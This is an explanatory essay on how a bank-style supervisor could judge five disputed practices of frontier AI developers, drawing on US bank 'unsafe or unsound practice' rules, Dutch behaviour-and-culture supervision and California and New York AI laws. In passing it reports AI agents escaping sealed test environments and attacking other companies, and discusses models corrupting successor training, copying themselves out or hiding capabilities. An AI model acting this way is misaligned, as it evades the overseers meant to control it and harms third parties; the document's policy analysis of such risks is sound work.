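# How a supervisor would judge five disputed practices of frontier AI developers

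## Frontier AI developers, supervisors and the five disputed practices

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments have begun to regulate these companies, and one proposal is to supervise them much as regulators supervise banks. The supervisors would be public officials with continuing access to a firm's non-public information and discretion over how to respond to what they find.

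Such a supervisor would soon face five practices on which informed people disagree. Developers test some new models for only days before release. They release some without a system card, the report that describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers publish a capable model's trained parameters for anyone to run. Developers also use new models internally without outside review, and they deliberately draw out dangerous capabilities to measure them. No authority has ruled on any of these practices the way a bank examiner rules on a bank's lending, so working out how a supervisor would rule means choosing a standard of prudence and applying it.

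Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of frontier AI developers in the United States at five to ten, with systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. "Most capable" is too vague a boundary for a law, so New York and California both define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 elementary calculations. Only a handful of models on the market in July 2026 were above that threshold, according to Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

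### A model's life, from training to monitoring

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model works through text from much of the internet and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Post-training then changes how it behaves, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Pretraining once took about 99 percent of the computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put post-training's share at 10 to 20 percent and rising. Because the developer can always train the current version further, a model has no single moment of completion.

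A developer can use a new model internally well before any customer sees it. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments towards the next model. The disputed practice at this stage is internal use without outside review, in which the developer alone decides which staff and systems get the model and under what monitoring, and nobody outside examines the decision. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so purely internal use does not count as deployment.

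Before releasing a model, the developer tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems, and checks whether its safeguards hold. In what specialists call elicitation, testers try to draw out the most the model can do instead of recording what it does by default. They may remove its refusals, give it tools or train it further on the dangerous task. The company may then temporarily have a more dangerous model than the one it intends to sell.

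Short testing means that the developer's own testers, or outside evaluators with early access, get days with a near-final model when they might have had weeks or months. Anything they do not get to before the launch date reaches the public unexamined.

Developers offer most frontier models through an interface, such as a chat application, and keep the weights on servers they control. They can then watch for misuse, tighten safeguards and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. This helps researchers with little money a good deal, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges, but the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

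A developer normally publishes the system card on the day it launches the model. When it releases a model without one, the card appears late or never. Customers and outside researchers can use the model but have no account from the developer of what it tested and found.

After release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and failures and tries to correct them. None of the five practices belongs to this stage, but short testing leaves more problems for monitoring to catch, and after an open-weight release, much of the model's use happens where the developer cannot observe it.

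The stages are less distinct in practice than on paper. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps three standard phases (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring) but acknowledges that AI agents blur them. Agents plan and act over many steps with little human attention, and tests before deployment poorly predict what they will do later. An official who inspected a system only at launch would miss much of its development and later behavior.

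### Supervision as access plus discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills describes supervision as combining officials' power to obtain information that a firm does not publish with the discretion to decide what to do with it. His model is banking, where a supervisor reads internal risk assessments, interviews employees at every level, looks at new products before they go on sale and asks for more information when something seems odd. The supervisor may then raise a concern privately, demand that the firm change a practice, delay a launch or take formal enforcement action. Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2025), in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe the relationship as sometimes cooperative and sometimes contentious. Wills thinks this mixture is useful, because a firm that is open with its supervisor can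 hope for more lenient treatment.

Neither power is much use without the other. Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work in a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an official who may ask for anything already needs discretion to choose what to ask for. If officials can only ask, they may see a disaster coming and be unable to act. Bennett says supervisors usually start with a firm's process for managing risk. At an AI developer, they would audit that process first and try to reproduce a safety result themselves only if it looked surprising. For that they might want the model's written reasoning, logs of its outputs and a version that doesn't refuse requests. He sees little need for them to have the training algorithms, which are commercially very sensitive.

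Legislatures more often write fixed rules, which can quickly become outdated in frontier AI. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which performed better when given more computing time per question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the threshold. They add that a numerical threshold gives firms a reason to keep their models just under it. A supervisor with access to the whole firm could have examined o1-mini regardless of the threshold.

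An audit gets closer to the facts, but it shows them only at one point in time. Bennett starts from this limitation in arguing for "dedicated continuous supervision". Sound banks have failed between scheduled examinations, and he expects AI to change at least as fast. Developers concentrate their safety tests around product launches, but he thinks the worst future risks will arise earlier, when a company uses its newest model for AI research. The model might corrupt its successor's training or copy itself out of the company's control, or someone might steal it.

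Bennett uses "continuous" to mean a steady flow of reports and meetings, plus deep examinations of particular topics. "Dedicated" means that a team stays with one firm long enough to know it well. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Bennett considers it a detail whether such a team has desks inside the company. Nuclear inspectors do, because the risks at a plant are physical, while British bank supervisors mostly do not.

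Lawsuits come after someone has been hurt. Wills doubts that liability law can deal with harm to a whole society, such as harm from a weapon made with a model's help. A court could bankrupt the developer for such harm and still leave most of the victims uncompensated.

### The case for supervising AI developers

In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation can do the job, where the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials so much latitude, and where supervision could actually work. He thinks frontier AI qualifies, largely because so little is known about its risks. Strict rules written today may block useful work without improving safety, but a government that can't see what the companies are doing would be slow to notice if the danger became real. Wills calls many of the risks, especially the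 most serious, speculative. That description is now somewhat out of date. By September 2026, Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, could mention several cases of AI agents that broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.

His scheme would begin with a statute that bars firms from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing, unless they submit to supervision. At first supervisors would mostly collect regular reports and share good safety practices among developers. If they found serious danger, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. They would also learn about capabilities and internal uses that a company had not announced. Without some such power, regulators face a circular problem that *Internal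 Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes. They need information before they can oversee internal systems, but only oversight would compel companies to provide it.

Supervision this close is expensive. Bennett finds it in full only in finance and nuclear power, where accidents cost a great deal and there are few firms or plants to supervise. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants, and he counts three to six American companies at the AI frontier. If frontier capabilities become cheap to reproduce, that number will grow and the expense of supervising every developer this closely will no longer be justified. He would then put smaller developers under a lighter regime. He also warns against reading too much into the precedents, since politics may explain them as well as merit does.

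### The weaknesses Wills concedes

Most of the problems with supervision come from the wide discretion it gives officials. They can treat like cases differently, which Wills accepts is hard to reconcile with the rule of law. Developers also face uncertainty, because they may not know whether a launch plan is acceptable until the supervisor has seen it. An overzealous supervisor could hold back useful products. The supervisor's job could also expand into matters such as privacy and discrimination, leaving too little attention for the gravest risks.

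The opposite danger is capture, in which supervisors come to serve the industry. This can happen because an official hopes for a job at the firm, or because daily contact leads officials to adopt the firm's outlook. Bennett admits that supervision is more prone to capture than more standardised regulation, because it relies heavily on judgement and much of it happens in confidence. The remedies he takes from Wills include reassigning supervisors to a different firm at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and putting the same question to several firms at once.

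None of this closes the pay gap. Thomas says a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. Wills replies that government can offer talented people public service and real authority. That will no doubt attract some, but an agency needs enough of them to question several of the best-staffed companies in the world.

Thomas would prefer a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's oversight, as FINRA does for American securities brokers. Google and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have backed versions of the idea. In Thomas's design, the organisation's staff would examine developers throughout each model's life, even if the model is never released, so they would review the disputed practices too.

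Supervisors' files would be an attractive target for hackers. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post attacking a proposal by two Wharton School professors to supervise AI labs like banks, doubts that the federal government could keep such secrets from Chinese spies or its own leakers. Bennett would address part of this problem by having examiners study a model's internals at the company's offices, without taking away a copy of the weights.

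The same blog post cites the bank failures of 2023 as evidence that examiners overlook elementary mistakes. The warning is reasonable, but Tarullo (2026) remarks that the purpose of bank supervision is so general that people can blame almost any bank failure at least partly on the supervisors.

Wills concludes that none of these problems makes the approach unworkable, but he says its success depends on how well legislators design the regime and on whom it employs.

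### Why disputed practices are a useful test

Success also depends on what supervisors regard as imprudent. Tarullo notes that Congress has never said how safe banks should be. Banking without any risk would mean far less lending, so supervisors have used their discretion to decide which practices to curtail. The most serious cases are legally classed as "unsafe or unsound" practices. Bank examiners have accepted measures such as value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose, and nuclear regulators have core damage frequency. But Bennett writes that there is no consensus on how to measure an AI model's safety.

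Easy cases do not help to fill that gap. A developer that falsified its test results would fail under any standard, so the ruling would not show which standard the supervisor used. Suppose a developer tests a model for five days, finds nothing alarming, keeps every promise it has published and does much as its rivals do. An examiner who holds firms to their own promises would find no fault, nor would one who compares them with competent peers. An examiner who wants positive evidence that the risk is low may object that five days of testing cannot provide it. The three examiners have the same facts but apply different standards. When qualified people argue about five days of testing, they are often disagreeing about the standard without saying so. Such cases also matter most to the firms, because a developer cannot predict the ruling.

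### New York's new office

The question will become practical on 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services (the state's bank regulator), will then start to receive reports from large frontier developers, including summaries of the risks they have assessed in their internal use of models. DIGIT opened registration for developers in November 2026, and the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the Act the same month, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. DIGIT's first full-time hire, announced in September, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company.

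DIGIT meets perhaps half of Wills's definition of a supervisor. Under the New York State Senate text, it can write rules and add reporting requirements, but it has no power to sit in on a developer's meetings or delay a release, and most penalties are left to the attorney general and the courts. A proposed second version of the Act would let regulators look further into how companies develop their models and would require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

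The US federal government is moving in the opposite direction. A federal order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The government's own arrangement for examining frontier models is voluntary, and Koonin (2026) dates it to an executive order of June 2026.

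## How bank supervisors decide that a practice is unsafe

DIGIT, or any other office that came to supervise AI developers, could borrow the test that bank examiners use. Since 1966 federal law has let supervisors order a bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", but Congress never defined the phrase, so until recently the office would have had to piece the test together from court cases. A binding definition took effect on 2 November 2026. It was issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, contains the rule and the agencies' reasons for it.

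If the agencies find a practice unsafe, they can use their strongest powers. They can order the bank to stop, fine it if it acted recklessly and, in extreme cases, end its deposit insurance.

### The two conditions

An unsafe practice is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it either has materially harmed the bank's financial condition or is likely to if the bank continues it. A single act or a failure to act can qualify.

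A practice must meet both conditions to be unsafe. Careful lending is not unsafe just because it loses a great deal of money, and a careless practice is not unsafe if it threatens only a small loss. Two commenters wanted the agencies to drop the prudence condition. The agencies refused because banks are in the business of taking risks, and without that condition a bank would be answerable for any large risk it took, however sensibly.

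Harm here means financial losses or other damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. A bad reputation does not count by itself. A computer failure or a break-in can count if it costs the bank enough money. Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's briefing for banks, gives the example of a cyber breach that leads to lawsuits or sends depositors elsewhere. The agencies do not define "material" with a number, but they expect to apply a lower threshold and demand more prudence at large and complex banks.

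The agencies did not define "likely" with a number either. They asked for views on 10 percent and 51 percent but adopted neither, saying that nobody can put a precise probability on future events. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a summary for bankers and examiners, contrasts likely harm with harm that is "merely possible". The agencies also did not specify how far ahead an examiner should look, writing that this depends on the facts, including how certain the projected conditions are and how large the harm could be.

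A practice also meets the harm condition if it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the fund from which the FDIC repays depositors of failed banks, even if the loss itself is unlikely. This becomes important when the test is applied to AI. The agencies give the example of a bank with poor arrangements for emergency funding. Its finances may be in good order today, but it is more likely to fail in a panic and cause the fund a loss.

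### Horne's older wording

The prudence condition dates from 1966, when Congress was considering the bill that gave regulators the power to order a bank to stop a practice. John Horne, chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, submitted a memorandum on what the power would cover. He described an unsafe practice as any action, or lack of action, that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be "abnormal risk or loss or damage" to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance funds. Members read his description into the record in both chambers, and in 1981 a federal appeals court called it the authoritative definition.

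The OCC and FDIC kept Horne's language on prudence but changed his language on harm, replacing possible consequences with likely ones and abnormal risk with material harm. Kress (2025), a business law professor at the University of Michigan, objected in a letter to the agencies that these changes add two restrictions and that the agencies had cited no court that imposed both. Better Markets (2025), an advocacy group, pointed out that an examiner can judge whether a risk is "abnormal" by comparing a bank with similar banks, but has to estimate the probability and size of a loss to apply "likely" and "material". The agencies replied that a word like "abnormal" would add no clarity and might confuse the size of a risk with whether it was prudent.

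Horne's definition still applies to individuals. The agencies had planned to apply the new definition to bank officers and employees too, but saw that one person's misconduct at a very large bank would rarely noticeably harm the bank's finances. That person could escape any penalty, move to a smaller bank and do the same there. So a director can still be held responsible for creating an abnormal risk of loss, even where the bank would not be.

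### Who decides what is prudent

Several commenters asked the agencies to spell out the generally accepted standards. One wanted a published list, with updates, and others wanted guidance on novel activities or a safe harbour for banks that followed recognised practice. The agencies declined all these requests. In the Federal Register, they call prudence a matter of examiner judgement, based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". Examiners must tell the bank the basis for a finding so that it can decide whether to appeal, but they don't have to support the finding with numbers.

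The agencies did settle two points about evidence from other banks. A bank does not have to adopt what examiners regard as best practice, even when they have seen it at the bank's peers. The agencies also kept the right to decide that a widespread practice is imprudent. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely because a competitor does better, and the bank cannot defend itself merely by pointing to competitors who do the same. (Courts have their own doctrine for cases where a whole trade follows a custom or the experts are split.)

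The banking agencies refuse to list unsafe practices and rely on "examiner judgement" instead. This is defensible for banks, because an examiner who calls a loan imprudent can draw on long experience of which loans went bad, and most bankers would recognise the reasons. An examiner of AI developers would have only a handful of companies to compare and a few years of experience, so the examiner's judgement would decide most of the case. An AI supervisor that also refused to write a list would still have to explain where its standard of prudence came from.

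### Findings that fall short of "unsafe"

Most of what examiners raise with a bank does not amount to an unsafe practice. The next level down is a matter requiring attention (MRA), a finding that the bank must take to its board and correct. An MRA has the same prudence condition as an unsafe practice but a lower bar for harm. The examiner must show that the practice "could reasonably be expected" to cause material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Speculation about future harm does not meet this bar.

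Examiners can also issue an MRA because a bank has broken a banking law, and they don't have to show that its finances are in danger. The agencies intend to do this only for substantive violations, which include repeated or systemic violations, those with more than a minimal effect on customers or on the accuracy of the books, and self-dealing by insiders. Examiners can't issue an MRA on this ground for a violation that hasn't happened yet, even if it is imminent.

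An observation is the mildest finding. The examiner names a weakness, but the bank does not have to fix it, tell its board or write a plan. Even if the bank ignores an observation at several examinations in a row, the examiner cannot escalate it to a matter requiring attention (MRA) until something in the bank or its surroundings changes. Examiners may still use the underlying facts when they rate the bank, so Crowell advises banks to record each observation and why they did or did not act on it.

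A bank's failure to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe practice. To act against the bank, the agencies would have to prove the two conditions or find another legal ground.

### The objections, and Silicon Valley Bank

The agencies received 36 comments on their draft. Supporters such as the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the focus on material financial risks. One commenter said that a high percentage of supervisory findings did not concern such risks and that bank staff spent more and more time satisfying examiners.

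Critics thought the new test would make supervisors act too late. Better Markets argued that waiting until material harm is likely will often leave no time to prevent it, which would defeat the purpose of supervision. The agencies answered that the words "if continued" let them act before a practice has hurt the bank, and that the lower standard for an MRA lets them act earlier still.

The agencies' example was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw uninsured money. The bank was badly exposed to rising interest rates. The agencies say that throughout 2022 an examiner could have considered a large rise in rates reasonably foreseeable, and that a bank's vulnerability to such a rise could have been grounds for a matter requiring attention (MRA). A foreseeable condition can be one of a range of possible outcomes and need not be the most likely.

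The example shows how the agencies expect supervisors to reason from a plausible change in conditions, through a weakness in the bank, to serious harm. It is less convincing as proof that the rule would have saved Silicon Valley Bank, because the agencies chose it with hindsight and claim only that the facts would have supported an MRA. Being slow to address that MRA would not by itself have been an unsafe practice.

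Kress's main objection concerned rare disasters, such as a long systems outage or a major cyberattack, that are improbable in any given year but ruinous if they occur. He feared that a bank could run obsolete software or put off spending on security without ever meeting the test for an unsafe practice, because disaster would remain unlikely on any given day. The agencies partly addressed his concern. In the explanation they published with the rule, they named unsupported operating systems and poor patching as weaknesses that attackers commonly exploit, and said that such a weakness could be an unsafe practice, depending on how severe and how likely the harm is. But they kept the word "likely" and said they would not base a finding on conduct that could cause material harm but probably won't.

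Commenters and the agencies disagreed more sharply about paperwork. Better Markets described weak policies, documentation and internal controls as root causes of later losses, and quoted the head of the federal audit office, who in 1977 praised the OCC for looking at causes before results. The agencies replied that commenters had not demonstrated this link and that it did not match their own experience. Examiners may still raise weak procedures in an observation, or in something stronger if the weaknesses meet the tests for harm. The agencies' answer may be adequate for a bank, where examiners can also look at the balance sheet. An AI developer has no safety measure equivalent to a capital ratio, so its test records and decision papers are a large part of the evidence.

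Other critics complained that the rule looks at banks one at a time and ignores danger to the financial system. The agencies agreed. They said that systemic risk is a separate concept, although banks that deal with their own most serious risks also make the system stronger.

### The same test for AI developers

To apply the test to AI, a supervisor would have to look for a different kind of harm. The bank rule protects the bank and the insurance fund, but the worst harm from a frontier model would fall on people with no connection to the developer, whose accounts might look healthy until it happened. The supervisor could instead use the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If "catastrophe" means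 an incident of that size, the bank rule becomes a scale of four possible rulings.

| Ruling | What the supervisor must find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | No weakness worth raising | Nothing |
| Observation | A weakness that falls short of an MRA | The developer may decline to act |
| MRA | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to lead to a catastrophe under current or foreseeable conditions, or a breach of an AI safety law | The developer must inform its board and correct the problem |
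| Unsafe practice | An imprudent practice that is likely, if continued, to lead to a catastrophe, or has already led to one | The supervisor may take formal enforcement action |

No authority has adopted this scale for AI. It is the bank rule with one substitution, which sets a threshold in lives and dollars for "material", a term the banking agencies left vague. "Likely" is still vague, and generally accepted standards of prudence are much harder to identify in AI than in banking.

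### A 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster

An invented example shows how much depends on the word "likely". Suppose a developer's practice carries a 1 percent chance each year of an incident that causes others $100 billion in damage. The expected cost is 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. Kress compared the same odds for a bank with a 50 percent chance of a $2 billion loss, which also has an expected cost of $1 billion, and called the two equally dangerous. An examiner could plausibly call the 50 percent risk likely, but hardly anyone would use that word for a 1 percent risk.

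On the plain wording, then, the practice is not unsafe. The developer's critics could answer that the agencies set no time limit and that the chance of disaster accumulates. It accumulates slowly, however. At 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 percent, and it takes 69 years to pass 50 percent. The agencies do allow an examiner to look further ahead when the potential harm is very large, but few AI practices will stay the same for even six years.

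A better argument for calling the practice unsafe draws on how the bank rule treats the deposit insurance fund. Like the victims of an AI disaster, the fund is an outsider that bears the losses from someone else's failure, and the rule protects it against a material *risk* of loss. An AI supervisor who gave the public the same protection would ask whether the practice was likely to present a material risk of catastrophe. A yearly 1 percent chance of $100 billion in damage could well qualify. A developer would certainly contest this reading, because it would undo most of what the agencies meant to achieve by choosing "likely". A legislature that wants supervisors to stop rare disasters should put the wording in the statute rather than leave an examiner to argue for it by analogy. Horne's original test would also work, since the disaster is a possible consequence and the risk is plainly abnormal.

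Whether the practice deserves an MRA depends on where the 1 percent comes from. Suppose the developer guards its model weights poorly, and its security staff estimate a 5 percent chance of theft each year and a 20 percent chance that the thieves would then cause the disaster, which multiply to 1 percent. The case resembles Silicon Valley Bank because theft is a reasonably foreseeable condition, the weakness is on record, and someone can trace how the weakness could lead to a theft. An examiner who also found the security imprudent would have good grounds for an MRA, although the developer could reply that even after a theft the disaster would probably not happen.

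If the 1 percent were only the average of some employees' guesses, and nobody could describe how the disaster would come about, the banking agencies would call the risk speculative. The examiner could make an observation, which the developer could decline every year.

An examiner who considers a practice prudent can issue at most an observation, however large the risk. The OCC and FDIC plan to train their examiners that harm alone, whether likely or actual, cannot support a matter requiring attention (MRA) or a finding of unsafe practice. If every developer took the same 1 percent risk and regarded it as normal, the supervisor would have to use its power to call a widespread practice imprudent, or do nothing.

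The number of developers also matters because small risks add up. If ten developers each ran an independent 1 percent annual risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6 percent a year and about 63 percent over a decade. A disaster within the decade would then be likely by any definition, even though no single developer's practice would be likely to cause one. Banking agencies can leave this combined risk to the officials who oversee the financial system as a whole. AI has no such officials, so a supervisor who judged each developer separately could find none of the ten unsafe.

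### The Dutch approach: how the decision was made

The American test concerns the consequences of a practice. The central bank of the Netherlands, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), also examines how a firm's leaders make decisions. According to DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, the bank started this work in 2010, after the financial crisis persuaded it that supervision based on figures and facts was no longer enough. It hired organisational psychologists alongside lawyers and specialists in managing change. These examinations supplement ordinary financial supervision.

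*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a four-stage examination used by DNB, the Dutch central bank. Supervisors first study the firm's strategy and governance and pick one important decision, such as buying another company or launching a new product. They then collect evidence about how the board made it. Board members complete a self-assessment survey and sit for individual interviews, which DNB considers the core of the method. Supervisors also watch a board meeting and may survey staff at every level. In the third stage, they draw preliminary conclusions and defend them before colleagues who took no part in the examination, to limit subjectivity. Finally, they take the findings to the board in what DNB calls a "challenging dialogue". If the board cannot see a serious problem, DNB starts telling it what to do and by when.

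Much of this depends on whether anyone could object. Slides that DNB prepared in 2015 list some of the questions, including how much room the chairman gives others to express their views, whether the board arranges for someone to argue the opposite case, and whether it brings in risk, compliance and audit staff early enough to make a difference. In its first 54 examinations, which covered banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices, DNB found chief executives who dominated docile boards, managers who blocked dissent, and decisions that leaders had made outside the official process.

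These questions would apply to an AI developer with little change. For a single model launch, a supervisor could find out who set the date, when the safety team saw the final version, whether anyone on that team wanted more time, and what happened to the request. It could do this without knowing whether the risk of disaster was 1 percent or 0.01 percent. It could also look at what the company rewards. At one bank that DNB examined, risk management was supposedly a priority, but senior managers paid close attention to commercial successes and none to deals that staff had turned down as too risky, so employees concluded that winning business mattered more than avoiding risk.

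Under the American rule, an examiner would usually issue no more than an observation about a poor decision process, unless they could connect it to material harm. The two approaches can still work together, because an examiner who learns that a developer overruled its own security staff has a better basis for calling the resulting practice imprudent.

### Does the Dutch method work?

The evidence is encouraging in places but inconclusive. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) reviews examinations at 19 Dutch and foreign banks since 2015. Most of the banks had deliberately tried to improve their decision-making, for example by sharing information earlier and recording the opinions of risk and compliance staff. At about half, those staff were still not sufficiently involved, and half had too favourable a view of their own risk culture. DNB was reporting on its own programme, had mostly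 chosen banks that already worried it, and had no comparison group of banks it had left alone. The review does not measure whether the banks lost less money or had fewer scandals.

Many boards adopted quick fixes without asking what had caused a problem. DNB also thinks its own detailed questions and demands for action may have reinforced this habit.

Outside opinion is mixed. Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB staff, senior managers at supervised firms, and lawyers and consultants who advised such firms. They did not set out to measure results, and their sample was not random. Several interviewees described real changes. DNB persuaded one chief executive to leave, and he later thanked it because he had known he was wrong for the job but had not found a graceful way out. In another case, a board member reacted angrily to the findings, but two years later the firm had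 made the changes. Elsewhere, a follow-up visit found little but resentment. One consultant said that clients postponed sensitive topics when a DNB observer was in the room. The researchers conclude that the programme's tangible effect "remains unproven", and doubt that it would transfer easily to larger banking systems with a different business culture.

One lawyer who had advised many boards thought the programme had changed them, but that far less would have changed if directors had not feared for their fitness assessments. Directors of Dutch financial firms must pass a separate test of fitness for office, and many believed that a bad report on behaviour and culture would count against them. DNB staff denied any direct connection between the two. If the lawyer is right, an AI supervisor would need more than psychologists to repeat the result. New York, for example, has no fitness test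 for the people who run AI companies.

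## Judging developers by their own commitments or by common practice

An AI supervisor could judge a developer's prudence by either of two standards. Under the commitments standard, the supervisor would hold each company to its own safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025. Under the common-practice standard, the supervisor would compare the company's conduct with what competent peers and experts accept as prudent. State laws on frontier AI rest mainly on commitments, while bank law and the law of negligence rely on common practice.

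### The case for holding developers to their word

A developer's own staff know its systems better than anyone outside does, so the developer can write rules that fit its models. It can also revise those rules in weeks, far faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

A published promise also gives fair notice, since a company can hardly claim not to know a standard it wrote itself. A breach is comparatively easy to prove, too. An examiner needs only the framework and the test records to show that a company skipped a particular test it had promised to run before every release, but would have to win a scientific argument to show that five days of testing was imprudent.

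California and New York have based their laws on this idea. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and must not mislead the public about whether it complies. New York's law has the same core requirements. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. Both states also require a public report with each new model.

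Neither law specifies which precautions a developer must take, so a developer that described a modest set and carried them out would comply. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them only to describe how they approach it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes the wording of both.

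The statutes and the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) show that the two regimes differ mainly in speed and penalties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same |
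| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York excuses a misleading statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The Act contains no such excuse for failing to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own promise could still break the law. The fines are small, however. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the best-known developers earn far more.

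A breach is easy to prove only with access to the company's records. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objected that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois partly addressed this problem with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits. An audit can establish whether a company kept its commitments, but it doesn't strengthen weak ones.

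### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The commitments standard had its first public test within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, and its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

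The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group reads the framework as requiring special safeguards against misalignment based on a High cybersecurity rating alone. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

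OpenAI read the same passage differently. It said the safeguards were needed only if High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card was meant to clarify this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the launch in any case.

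OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards depend on long-range autonomy, which the company cannot yet measure well. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy among the areas for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. By February 2026 the company still had no definitive way to assess it and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI assumed the worst when it lacked definitive evidence about the model's hacking ability, but it accepted the reassuring result when it lacked a definitive test for autonomy. There may be a good reason for the difference, and an examiner would want OpenAI to explain it.

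There is no public sign that the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex has been resolved or has led to a ruling or a fine. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a different matter and mentioned that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

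California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the events behind the subpoena. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The state sued under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

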